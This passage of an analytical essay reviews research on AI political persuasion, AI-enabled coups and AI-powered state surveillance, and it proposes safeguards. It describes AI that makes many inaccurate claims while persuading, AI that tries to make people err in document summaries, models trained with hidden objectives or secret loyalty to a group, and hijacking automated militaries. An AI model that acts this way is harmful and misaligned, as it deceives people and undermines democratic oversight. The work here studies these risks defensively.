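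Opinions about well-known candidates moved less. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that remained a month later. Lin's team repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. Smithsonian magazine reports that ratings there moved by about ten points on average. The effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts, where the AI argued about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Voters probably had weaker opinions about the measure than about Trump.

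Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. The AI still did better:

| Persuader | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
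|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its lead may therefore be smaller in spoken conversation, where it can't deliver long replies instantly.

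The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If the effects had kept shrinking by 60% a month, roughly the rate in the first month of the 2025 experiments, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. The fading seems to slow over time, so a small part of the change may last.

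A would-be ruler also needs people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Factual argument was the best way to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. AI might therefore help a leader mobilize followers even if it converted few opponents, although signing a petition takes far less commitment than joining a strike or disobeying an order.

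### What makes AI persuasive

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured which changes to a model made it more persuasive:

| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Different later training of GPT-4o, with the model's size unchanged | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
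| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

These results suggest that a large capability lead might bring only a small lead in persuasion. A rival whose model used a tenth of the computing power would be only 1.6 points behind. The method of picking replies raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Many such models run on a laptop. A developer could still gain a few points with a secret training method, and the trend may not hold for models far stronger than those of 2025.

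Researchers disagree about whether tailoring messages to the individual makes them more persuasive. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an experiment in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles worked significantly better.

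Most of the changes that increased persuasion made the AI use more factual claims. Each extra claim went with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points, but the claims became less accurate. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to argue with information. Under the most persuasive settings, the AI made between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation (29.7% of 22.1 claims), compared with an average of about one (16% of 5.6).

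The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. People are bad at noticing inaccuracy. In the contest with debaters, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

### Tests of defenses

AI persuasion can correct false beliefs as well as promote them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 paper by Costello and colleagues in which GPT-4 tried to talk 2,190 people out of a conspiracy theory they believed, over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by 16.5 points, and the effect persisted two months later. A 2025 paper by Boissin and colleagues reported that such conversations also work when people think they are talking to a human expert. However, *Perceived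 Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites later work in which AI promoted conspiracy beliefs.

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether warnings make people harder to persuade. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants abandoned their belief. Another group first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources biased against their party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. The warning made people argue back more, and 22.1% of this group abandoned their belief. Their average change in opinion was 28% smaller than that of the group without a warning.

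Most of the AI's persuasive effect remained even with this strong warning. The AI argued for the experts' view, so by reducing that effect, the warning protected mistaken beliefs. An attacker could use the same kind of warning to turn people against an honest adviser.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little, alone, to reduce its persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human.

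AI has made it practical to fact-check whole conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate 466,769 claims in their 2025 experiments, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But removing every inaccurate claim from the most persuasive conversations would reduce their 15.9-point effect by only about 2 points, assuming each claim contributes 0.3 points, and the accurate claims that remained could still mislead people by presenting only one side.

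Another defense is inoculation, which means showing people a weakened example of a manipulative technique before they encounter the real thing. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 review of many experiments that found robust effects, including resistance to arguments that the inoculation had not covered. In a later field experiment, researchers showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users, so the method can reach many people. However, this evidence does not come from long conversations with AI.

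### Why elections are harder to move

Researchers pay participants in experiments to read what the AI writes, but a campaign has to win people's attention first. Chen and colleagues took this into account in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. Chatbots did about as well as a persuasive video in the first experiment and as real campaign advertisements in the second. In the first, the chatbot and the video each raised support for a policy on college tuition for immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

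Chen and colleagues' chatbots did not outperform people, perhaps because they wrote so little. A typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words in the whole conversation, about as many as the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single reply.

The team then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They got 55 conversations for about $200, at $3.68 each including computing costs. If each conversation had the same lasting effect as in the experiment, one extra vote would cost $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this estimate to $53. The researchers estimated that a vote won through ordinary advertising costs $100.

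That comparison is generous to chatbots because it assumes that advertisements are only 1% as effective in real life as in an experiment, while conversations lose none of their effect. The median estimate for advertisements among the experts the researchers consulted was 14%. At that rate, the same method puts the cost of a vote won through advertising at about $7, far less than one won through a chatbot.

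Chatbot campaigns were also hard to scale up. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing such an invitation to 130 million Americans would win 57,000 votes, an average of about 1,100 per state, which could decide only a very close race.

Mass-produced content also has to reach people before it can persuade them. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda changed opinions about as much as real propaganda, but distributing such material often costs more than writing it. When AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models, they found little sign that people had widely shared the content. This evidence predates the 2026 elections, and the operations that investigators catch may be the clumsy ones.

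### AI advice in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some voters asked AI to research their ballots and even to help them choose candidates, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that about half of American adults used chatbots, and that about 42% of those users (about a fifth of all adults) searched for information with them. Some chatbots gave wrong facts about voting or recommended candidates. Campaigns also experimented with AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

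These reports show that an AI adviser avoids the cost of finding an audience, which made Chen and colleagues' chatbots hard to expand, but they do not show whether AI changed anyone's vote. Suppose a campaign's AI reaches 1% of voters and moves them by 13 points, while a slightly biased adviser reaches 20% and moves them by 2. The campaign shifts average opinion by 0.13 points and the adviser by 0.4, about three times as much. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the general case for counting how many people a message reaches.

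### Quiet bias

A biased AI adviser can influence people without arguing openly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with an AI that suggested text. The suggestions favored one side, and the writers' beliefs moved 13 points in that direction. Fewer than 30% noticed the bias. By contrast, participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

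The company that supplies an AI adviser could gain more from AI persuasion than any of its customers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in a 2026 paper that even if rival campaigns can all use the same model, its developer can decide which positions it will argue for. If an adviser with 100 million users persuaded 1% of them, it would win over a million people.

Outsiders can look for such bias by asking an AI adviser the same question thousands of times and comparing its answers with those of other models. This may miss bias that appears only with certain users, or only in the week before an election. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have already trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but experts disagree about whether security measures will prevent such tampering in practice.

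Bias can also be accidental. Lin and colleagues told their models to stay factual, but the models made more inaccurate claims when supporting right-leaning candidates than when supporting left-leaning ones.

### Pressure on a few officials

An attacker who needs to influence only a few officials can afford to spend heavily on each one. Spending $1 million on each of 100 officials would cost $100 million. AI could study each person's history, write to them for months, or find material for blackmail. None of the experiments above tested such methods. Officials know more than most participants and have more to lose, but an attacker would have much longer than ten minutes.

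Officials who rely on AI to summarize long documents may be easier to mislead than to persuade. Bengio and colleagues describe a small experiment in which 108 people worked on realistic tasks involving 40,000-word documents. Although the participants had money at stake, an AI that was trying to cause mistakes raised their error rate by 40 percentage points in half an hour.

How well an institution resists persuasion depends partly on how many people must agree to a decision. Suppose AI raises the chance of persuading each official from 10% to 30%, and officials decide independently. If an attacker needs all five members of a committee, its chance of success rises from 0.001% to only 0.24%. If it needs just one of the five, the chance rises from 41% to 83%. The committee loses much of its protection if all five members ask the same biased AI for advice, because they may then make the same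 mistake. The number of people needed matters for coups, because a group planning one may need to persuade only a few well-placed officials.

### Competing voices or a single channel

None of these experiments had two AI advocates argue opposite sides to the same person, so the effect of competition is uncertain. If opposing effects subtracted, an AI that moved opinion by 12.9 points would have a net effect of 4.6 points against an elite debater who moved it by 8.3, and none against an equally persuasive AI. They would offset each other only among people both sides reached, and whichever side spoke last might have an advantage because the effects fade over time.

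An actor that controlled every channel would keep the whole persuasive effect and could renew it before it faded. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that scholars generally assume the effects of partisan media build up with repetition. If a monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change lasted until the next one, the total would approach 17 points. Someone who consulted the same adviser every day might move further, though people's existing beliefs set limits that these experiments cannot measure.

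A first mover that wanted lasting control through persuasion alone would need a near-monopoly on the communication channels people use. A more persuasive model would not be enough, because rivals could soon build a similar one and the effects of a single campaign would mostly fade. For a narrower goal, such as winning one close election or turning one official, a temporary lead over rivals might be enough.

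A company could approach such a monopoly if most people came to rely on its adviser for news as well as answers. A government could do so by requiring everyone to use an approved adviser and censoring the alternatives. In a country with several independent advisers, a user who doubts one adviser's answer can ask another adviser.

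## How a small group could overpower its own state

In a coup, a small group illegally takes over its own state, usually by force or the threat of force. Its members start inside the state and need to control only the few institutions whose orders everyone else follows. They do not have to win over most voters or defeat the whole army.

Nuclear weapons are useless against a coup, and soldiers may not know whom to fight, as they would if a foreign army invaded. They may get conflicting orders from two people who both claim to be the lawful commander. To stop the coup, they have to recognize that an attack is under way, decide which side is the attacker, and then choose to resist their own colleagues.

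In the podcast episode *46* (Filan, 2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, described two main kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on his power one by one, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson thinks AI could make a third kind possible, in which the leaders of an AI company take over a powerful country. The closest precedents are coups that rich American companies arranged in poor countries.

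### Why a tenth of an army can be enough

*Seizing power*, by the political scientist Singh, draws on data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. It treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side. It is hard to tell who is winning while a coup is in progress, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out that guessing wrong is very dangerous.

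A simple calculation shows why officers who like their government may still let it fall. Suppose an officer gains G if he resists and the coup fails, loses L if he resists and it succeeds, and neither gains nor loses by standing aside. If q is the chance that resistance will succeed, he should resist only if

q > L / (G + L)

If an officer would lose three times as much from failed resistance to a coup as he would gain from successful resistance, he needs to be at least 75% sure of winning before he resists. He will be more confident if he expects the other officers to resist too. The same officers, with the same opinions, will therefore defeat the coup if they all expect one another to resist, and let it succeed if they expect one another to stand aside.

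A tenth of an army can prevail if most of the rest stands aside. If the other nine tenths fought back, the plotters' troops would have to be nine times as effective to match them under Lanchester's linear law, and 81 times under his square law. If eight of those nine tenths stood aside, the two sides would be equal in size. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. In one case, 150 soldiers overthrew a president.

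Coups have a strong first-strike advantage because a visible early success can decide the outcome with little fighting. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, traditionally by seizing a radio station and announcing victory. The appearance of winning can also defeat a stronger side. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, gives the example of the 1991 Soviet coup. The plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the coup. The plotters lost confidence in their own troops and called off an attack on parliament.

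Orbach doubts Singh's claims that ideology and civilians hardly matter, partly because seven of the eight case studies in Singh's book come from Ghana. In Japan in 1936, more than a thousand rebel soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers considered joining them until the emperor ordered the army to crush the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station, but President Erdogan addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Both cases fit the idea of a coordination game and suggest that a trusted authority who can still reach the public may lead people to expect the coup to fail.

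### What exclusive access to AI could add

Forethought is concerned that a few people might have AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power, while everyone else has much weaker AI. If everyone had the stronger AI, rival groups could keep one another in check.

Access to the most capable AI could narrow to a small group in two steps. First, the number of developers could shrink because of rising costs, faster progress by whoever first automates AI research, or a government merger of all the leading projects. Second, access could narrow within the remaining projects. A chief executive could demand unrestricted use of the best model, a head of state could demand it on grounds of national security, and AI could replace the researchers who now need access to do their jobs. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* reports that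 a recent executive order gives parts of the US government privileged access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This shows how unequal access can begin for ordinary security reasons, though it is far from exclusive control.

Exclusive access to advanced AI could help a group design weapons. Building a private army is normally slow and requires many workers, any of whom might report it. Automated laboratories and factories could do the work without them. But the group would still need to obtain those factories, and if output took about a year to double, as Binder estimates for a fully automated economy, it would be hard to build a large force before anyone noticed. A company that already owned many general-purpose robots and factories could build one faster.

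Better strategic advice could also help a group less visibly, for example by finding gaps in the law, choosing allies and timing each move. Davidson told Filan that he expected AI to become good at this later than at coding or mathematics, because an AI rarely gets a quick, clear signal of whether a political plan has succeeded. A group might also control an AI adviser that most officers relied on. If the adviser told them all at once that the army supported a coup, each officer might stand aside because he expected the others to.

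Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough alone. He thinks its most obvious use would be to place AI systems that openly or secretly obey the group in the government and the army. The group could also try to take control of machines the army already has.

### When automated forces are easy to hijack

Human soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, and in established democracies they almost always would, but a robot obeys whoever controls its software. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a cyberattack on an automated army may therefore give the attacker the army's power, rather than only disabling it.

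Suppose a government has 100 equally capable machines. If an attacker disables 30 of them, the government still has 70 and the attacker has none. If the attacker seizes those 30 instead, it has 30 machines against the government's 70, and needs to disable only 40 more for the two sides to have equal numbers.

Forethought thinks one group might be able to hijack many military machines at once because the machines could share the same flaws. If one developer's AI designed most of an army's systems in a hurry, it might reuse the same software throughout. A small lead in hacking would then be enough to take control, but even a large lead would not help if the defenders had already fixed every flaw.

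Real armies probably lie between these extremes. Davidson expects an automated military to consist of hundreds of specialized systems that interact in complicated ways. Contractors would review the designs, and armed forces already look for foreign sabotage. He thinks an AI company might find it too hard to keep hidden control over all these systems. But a group that needed only a tenth of the force would not have to control every system.

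### Several suppliers

Forethought recommends that armies buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could subvert enough of them to stage a coup. How much this helps depends on what the other machines do. Suppose suppliers provide equal shares of the force, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of hijacking each supplier's machines:

| Suppliers | Chance of hijacking most of the force | Chance of hijacking at least one supplier's machines |
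|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 67% |

Adding suppliers of military AI makes the state safer if the systems outside the attacker's control would resist, because the attacker would then need most of the force. If those systems would stand aside, one supplier's systems may be enough, and every new supplier gives the attacker another chance. Davidson told Filan that if 10% of military AI systems were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the plotter could win.

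Human soldiers may stand aside out of fear, but an army can only use machines whose behavior it has decided in advance. A robot designed to oppose an unlawful seizure of power would not give up because of a false radio announcement. But it would have to judge which side was acting unlawfully, which may be hardest during an executive coup.

The suppliers must also be independent. If they all used the same company's AI to design their weapons, that company might be able to subvert every supplier's weapons. Davidson suggests that one company's AI operate a robot and another's be able to shut it down. With the same 20% chance of hijacking each system, an attacker would control both only 4% of the time. But an attacker who hijacked just the shutdown system could turn off the loyal machines. Forethought proposes emergency switches that people control and that do not rely on a neural network's judgment.

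Protection against hackers does not stop a commander who has legal control of the machines. Forethought therefore wants to prevent any one person from commanding enough of them to stage a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, or orders could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a court able to veto them. A plotter would then have to win over many people again. More tentatively, Forethought suggests a rule that autonomous weapons must never fire on the country's own citizens.

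The United States already uses several AI suppliers, though not to prevent coups. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced on May 1, 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2026), names eight companies whose AI it will use on classified networks, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. The official aim was to avoid "AI vendor lock", according to Fudan University. The eight companies' systems may not all be independent, because a cloud company may run another company's model.

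The Pentagon signed agreements with six AI companies for classified work after a deal with Anthropic collapsed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). Having several suppliers makes it harder for one company to stage a coup, but it also lets a government replace a company that refuses an order. This can weaken companies' ability to check the head of state, unless the law holds every supplier to the same limits.

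### Why courts and legislatures need their own AI

Outsiders can stop a group from taking over only if they notice its preparations. AI companies may be unable to notice them, because government contracts often forbid the companies to keep data on how officials use their models. Legislatures often lack access and technical staff, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

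People would need help to check the work of an automated government. Suppose a million AI agents each take 100 actions a day. A legislature with 100 investigators, each reviewing 1,000 actions a day, would see 0.1% of the total. An AI that flagged one action in every 100,000 would leave each investigator ten cases a day. It could also connect actions that look innocent on their own, such as a change to one agency's software and an unusual order to another.

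This requires the government to keep records and let overseers read them. Forethought proposes that US law require comprehensive logs of government AI use and protect whistleblowers who take classified concerns to Congress. Suspicious behavior could automatically trigger a report to a court or congressional committee. AI may be easier to audit than human officials because it often writes out its reasoning and leaves records of what it does.

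An executive branch with a much stronger AI model than its overseers have may be able to hide its plans from them. If both use the same company's model, a hidden loyalty in it could affect the overseers' work as well as the executive's. Forethought therefore wants legislators from all major parties, auditors and regulators to have the same access to general-purpose AI as the head of state. It would restrict access to AI that can design weapons, but have several government bodies oversee how that AI is used.

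Courts and legislatures can also help soldiers coordinate in refusing illegal orders. If they clearly and publicly declare an order illegal, every unit hears it at the same time and knows that the others have heard it too. Some South Korean commanders refused orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. If AI lets plotters act within hours, judges who need weeks to examine the evidence will rule too late, but faster analysis could help them rule in time.

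Making military AI obey a court without question would let the judges seize power. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, but such an AI would obey. Forethought suggests that the AI might instead follow its prediction of what the judges would decide in good faith, but concedes that this standard is hard to define.

### Whether it could happen in a mature democracy

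Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Forethought argues that this is because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, and that machines that replaced them might not be. That is a good reason not to rely on the historical record once armies can operate without people, but a weak reason to expect a coup while armies still depend on soldiers, as even Russia's and Ukraine's do. Executive coups are a more immediate concern, since elected leaders have dismantled democracies without automated armies.

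Many powerful people would also resist, because they would lose their positions. 80,000 Hours accepts this but warns that they might not understand what was happening in time, especially if AI progress was very fast or the plotters hid their actions. Forethought is more hopeful because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even ambitious leaders have reason to support safeguards now. A determined leader could later remove some of them, but safeguards might still stop people who would seize power only if it were easy.

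Resistance can also continue after a coup. Davidson told Filan that widespread discontent eventually led a military government in Ghana to hand power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers needed the rest of society to keep the country running. A regime that could replace strikers and officials with AI would have less reason to give up power.

The best-supported objection at present is that a large lead is hard to keep secret. OpenAI matched Anthropic's Mythos within weeks of its announcement, and Filan argues that employees who move between companies spread ideas and would talk about a plot. Forethought replies that AI could replace those employees and speed up research, which would make a short lead matter much more. If AI made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old rate. A government that merged all its country's projects might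 gain a lead of several years.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, though he called the number "very made up". The estimate covers every route, including AI that is openly or secretly loyal to a leader. The risk from exclusive access to advanced AI should be lower while several developers have similar capabilities, and higher if one pulls ahead without the others knowing. Reviewing models before release does little to reveal such a lead, because a group planning a coup would have no reason to release its best model.

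## Government surveillance against citizens' privacy and coordination tools

Rulers have to deal with the population whether they seized power or gained it legally. Citizens can strike, protest or refuse to obey, but this works only if enough of them do it together.

AI makes it much cheaper for a government to secretly read the messages of people who are trying to organize. Suppose 50 million people each send 100 short messages a day. If a human censor can read 5,000 messages a day, reading them all would take a million censors. A small AI model could do it for $10,000 a day, assuming 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per message and a price of 10 cents per million tokens.

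### What each side gains

A government can also use AI to link records. Phone locations, payments and camera footage can together show who meets whom, even if the government can't read their messages. AI can use these records to estimate who is likely to join a protest. It can also make censorship more selective. A government could hide one post about a march from people who live near the route instead of blocking the whole platform. It could also automate punishment, for example by freezing a protester's bank account, without relying on an official who might choose not to act.

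Citizens have tools of their own, some of which are older than modern AI:

| Tool | What it gives citizens | How a government can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message | Hack the phone, or make the app scan messages before it encrypts them |
| Messaging that hides contacts | Outsiders cannot see who talks to whom | Infiltrate the group or block the app |
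| Anonymous credentials | People can prove that they belong to a group, such as a union, without revealing their names | Pressure whoever issues the credentials |
| AI that searches documents | Journalists can find abuses in millions of pages | Keep fewer records or hide them |
| AI that translates and drafts | Groups can organize faster and across languages | Cut off access to the model |

### Why the first few protesters matter most

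A protest can fail even if almost everyone wants it to succeed. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains this by giving each person a threshold, the number of other people who must join before that person does. Joining becomes safer as a crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one member.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1. These two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still start, but nobody else would join.

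The same reasoning shows what various kinds of repression would achieve:

| Change to the original crowd | Number who join |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 0 beforehand | 0 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 10 beforehand | 10 |
| Police arrest the person with threshold 50 beforehand | 50 |
| Everyone's threshold rises by 1 | 0 |

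If the police arrested one person at random, about 50 people would still protest on average. If they used AI to choose whom to arrest, one arrest would prevent the whole protest. The other 99 people would remain free and just as unhappy as before.

Real crowds are less fragile, because a little randomness in people's behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Suppose each of the other 99 people in the crowd that stopped at one protester had a 1% chance of joining on impulse. At least one would do so 63% of the time, and then everyone else would follow.

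A government can still make a large difference by frightening everyone slightly. In Granovetter's general model, the share of people protesting at the next step is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share protesting now and F(x) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than x. The protest stops growing when F(r) = r. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Nearly everyone ends up protesting. If new cameras raise the average threshold to 27%, fewer than 4% do.

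Private communication can reverse this by making people feel safer, and can also let them coordinate before anyone takes a risk. An encrypted app could let people secretly pledge to march if enough others will, and announce the march only when there are enough pledges to satisfy everyone who made one. The crowd that stopped at one protester would now march together, because even the most hesitant person needs only 99 others. Anonymous credentials could stop the police from flooding the app with fake pledges. The plan would still fail if many people pledged and then stayed home.

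Small changes matter this much only when a society is already close to mass protest, which is hard to detect. Granovetter warns against inferring people's opinions from what a crowd does. A quiet square might be full of people waiting for someone else to start. A ruler who could read private messages would have a better idea than the citizens of how close they were to revolt.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

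The best evidence that AI can suppress unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of facial-recognition AI purchases by the police and other security agencies, drawn from a database of about three million government contracts.

A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) led security agencies to increase their purchases of this AI by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter.

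Whether police AI reduced unrest was hard to measure, because agencies bought more of it where they faced more unrest. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which the police cannot control. Some weather makes unrest more likely when people elsewhere in China are already protesting. The researchers compared how strongly such weather affected unrest in prefectures with different amounts of police AI. An extra standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect by a quarter. Police AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half, while cameras alone did not reduce it.

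AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result is less likely to merely reflect better-run local governments. But the estimate for police AI is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to twice the estimate. Police AI was also not distributed at random, so something else that came with it could explain part of the result. The data also predate AI that could read and understand messages well.

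Repression also helped the AI industry. After companies won their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, they produced about ten more software products over two years, an increase of 49%. They also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI development can strengthen each other, although they do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

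### Shutting down the internet

Many governments still use the much cruder method of shutting down the internet. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* reports that only 28 countries had shutdowns in 2016, and lists the United States among the countries that had their first in 2025.

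In the threshold model, a shutdown works by hiding how many people have already joined. Shutdowns also interrupt business and payments, which may be one reason most are short. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025*, which counts far fewer events than Access Now, finds that 70.8% lasted a day or less.

Some governments keep selected users or websites online during internet shutdowns. If officials, banks and favored companies stay connected, a government can more easily keep everyone else offline for long periods. Iran blocked almost all internet access for 20 days during protests in January 2026, and for about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in February, according to VPNLab's summary, *Freedom on the Net 2026*. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) reports that Iran rearranged its internet services so that only a privileged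 few could reach global platforms. In Russia, President Putin tightened control over internet providers so that approved websites would keep working during shutdowns.

Internet shutdowns do not always keep a government in power. Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, shut down the internet during the 2024 protests and still fell from power within weeks. Freedom House finds that internet freedom has improved strongly in countries that removed repressive leaders.

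Freedom House found that internet freedom declined worldwide for the 16th year in a row. Only 9.1% of internet users live in countries it rates as free, according to *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026). The United States is still rated free, but its score has fallen, partly because federal authorities conducted mass surveillance of online activists. These ratings combine many kinds of repression, so they cannot show how much of the decline is due to AI.

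### Scanning messages before encryption

If a government can't break encryption, it can have phones check messages before encrypting them, which is called client-side scanning. An app might compare each picture with a list of illegal images and report any match. The encryption still works, but it no longer keeps the message private from the scanner.

Since 2022, the European Union has been negotiating a law on searching private messages for child sexual abuse. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains that an interim law allows companies to scan messages that are not end-to-end encrypted until April 2028. At least nine governments want the permanent law to let companies look for known and new abuse images, and for adults who approach children for sex. The European Parliament wants to allow only searches for known images, aimed at specific users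 and approved in advance.

By the summer of 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages from scanning. On December 1, a leaked document showed that Ireland, which was leading the talks for the governments, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encryption. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the German Bar Association warned this could permit client-side scanning. Negotiators hope to finish on December 8. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists have urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

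Supporters of scanning for child abuse images have a serious case. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organization, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy. But the same scanner could also look for a protest flyer if someone added it to the list of images to match. Users would have trouble checking that list, because nobody can publish the abuse images on it.

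New images and suspicious conversations are harder to find than known images because software has to assess their content instead of matching them to stored copies. Suppose people send a billion messages a day and 1,000 of them involve abuse. If AI catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it finds 900 real cases and raises about a million false alarms. That many false alarms would be a serious problem for police who need evidence for a court, but might not bother a ruler who only wants people to be afraid.

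Some surveillance does not require reading messages. Indian rules require large messaging services to be able to identify a message's first sender when a court or authorized official orders it. Such orders are limited to serious offenses, including threats to public order. In the threshold model, a government gains most by finding the first sender.

### Networks, app stores and open-weight models

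A secure app is useful only if people can install it and connect to others. Most people get their apps from Apple or Google, so a government can restrict many people's access to an app by pressuring two companies. In 2019, Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police. People can sometimes install apps from elsewhere, and nearby phones can pass messages directly during an internet shutdown. But some people give up at each extra step, and in the threshold model, losing a few early participants can stop a protest.

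AI services give governments another point of control. If activists use a company's model to translate leaflets or plan a strike, the company may have a record of it, and a government could demand that record or have the activists' accounts closed. An open-weight model run on a laptop avoids both problems. But security agencies can download the same model, and a state too poor to hire a million censors can run it on everyone's messages.

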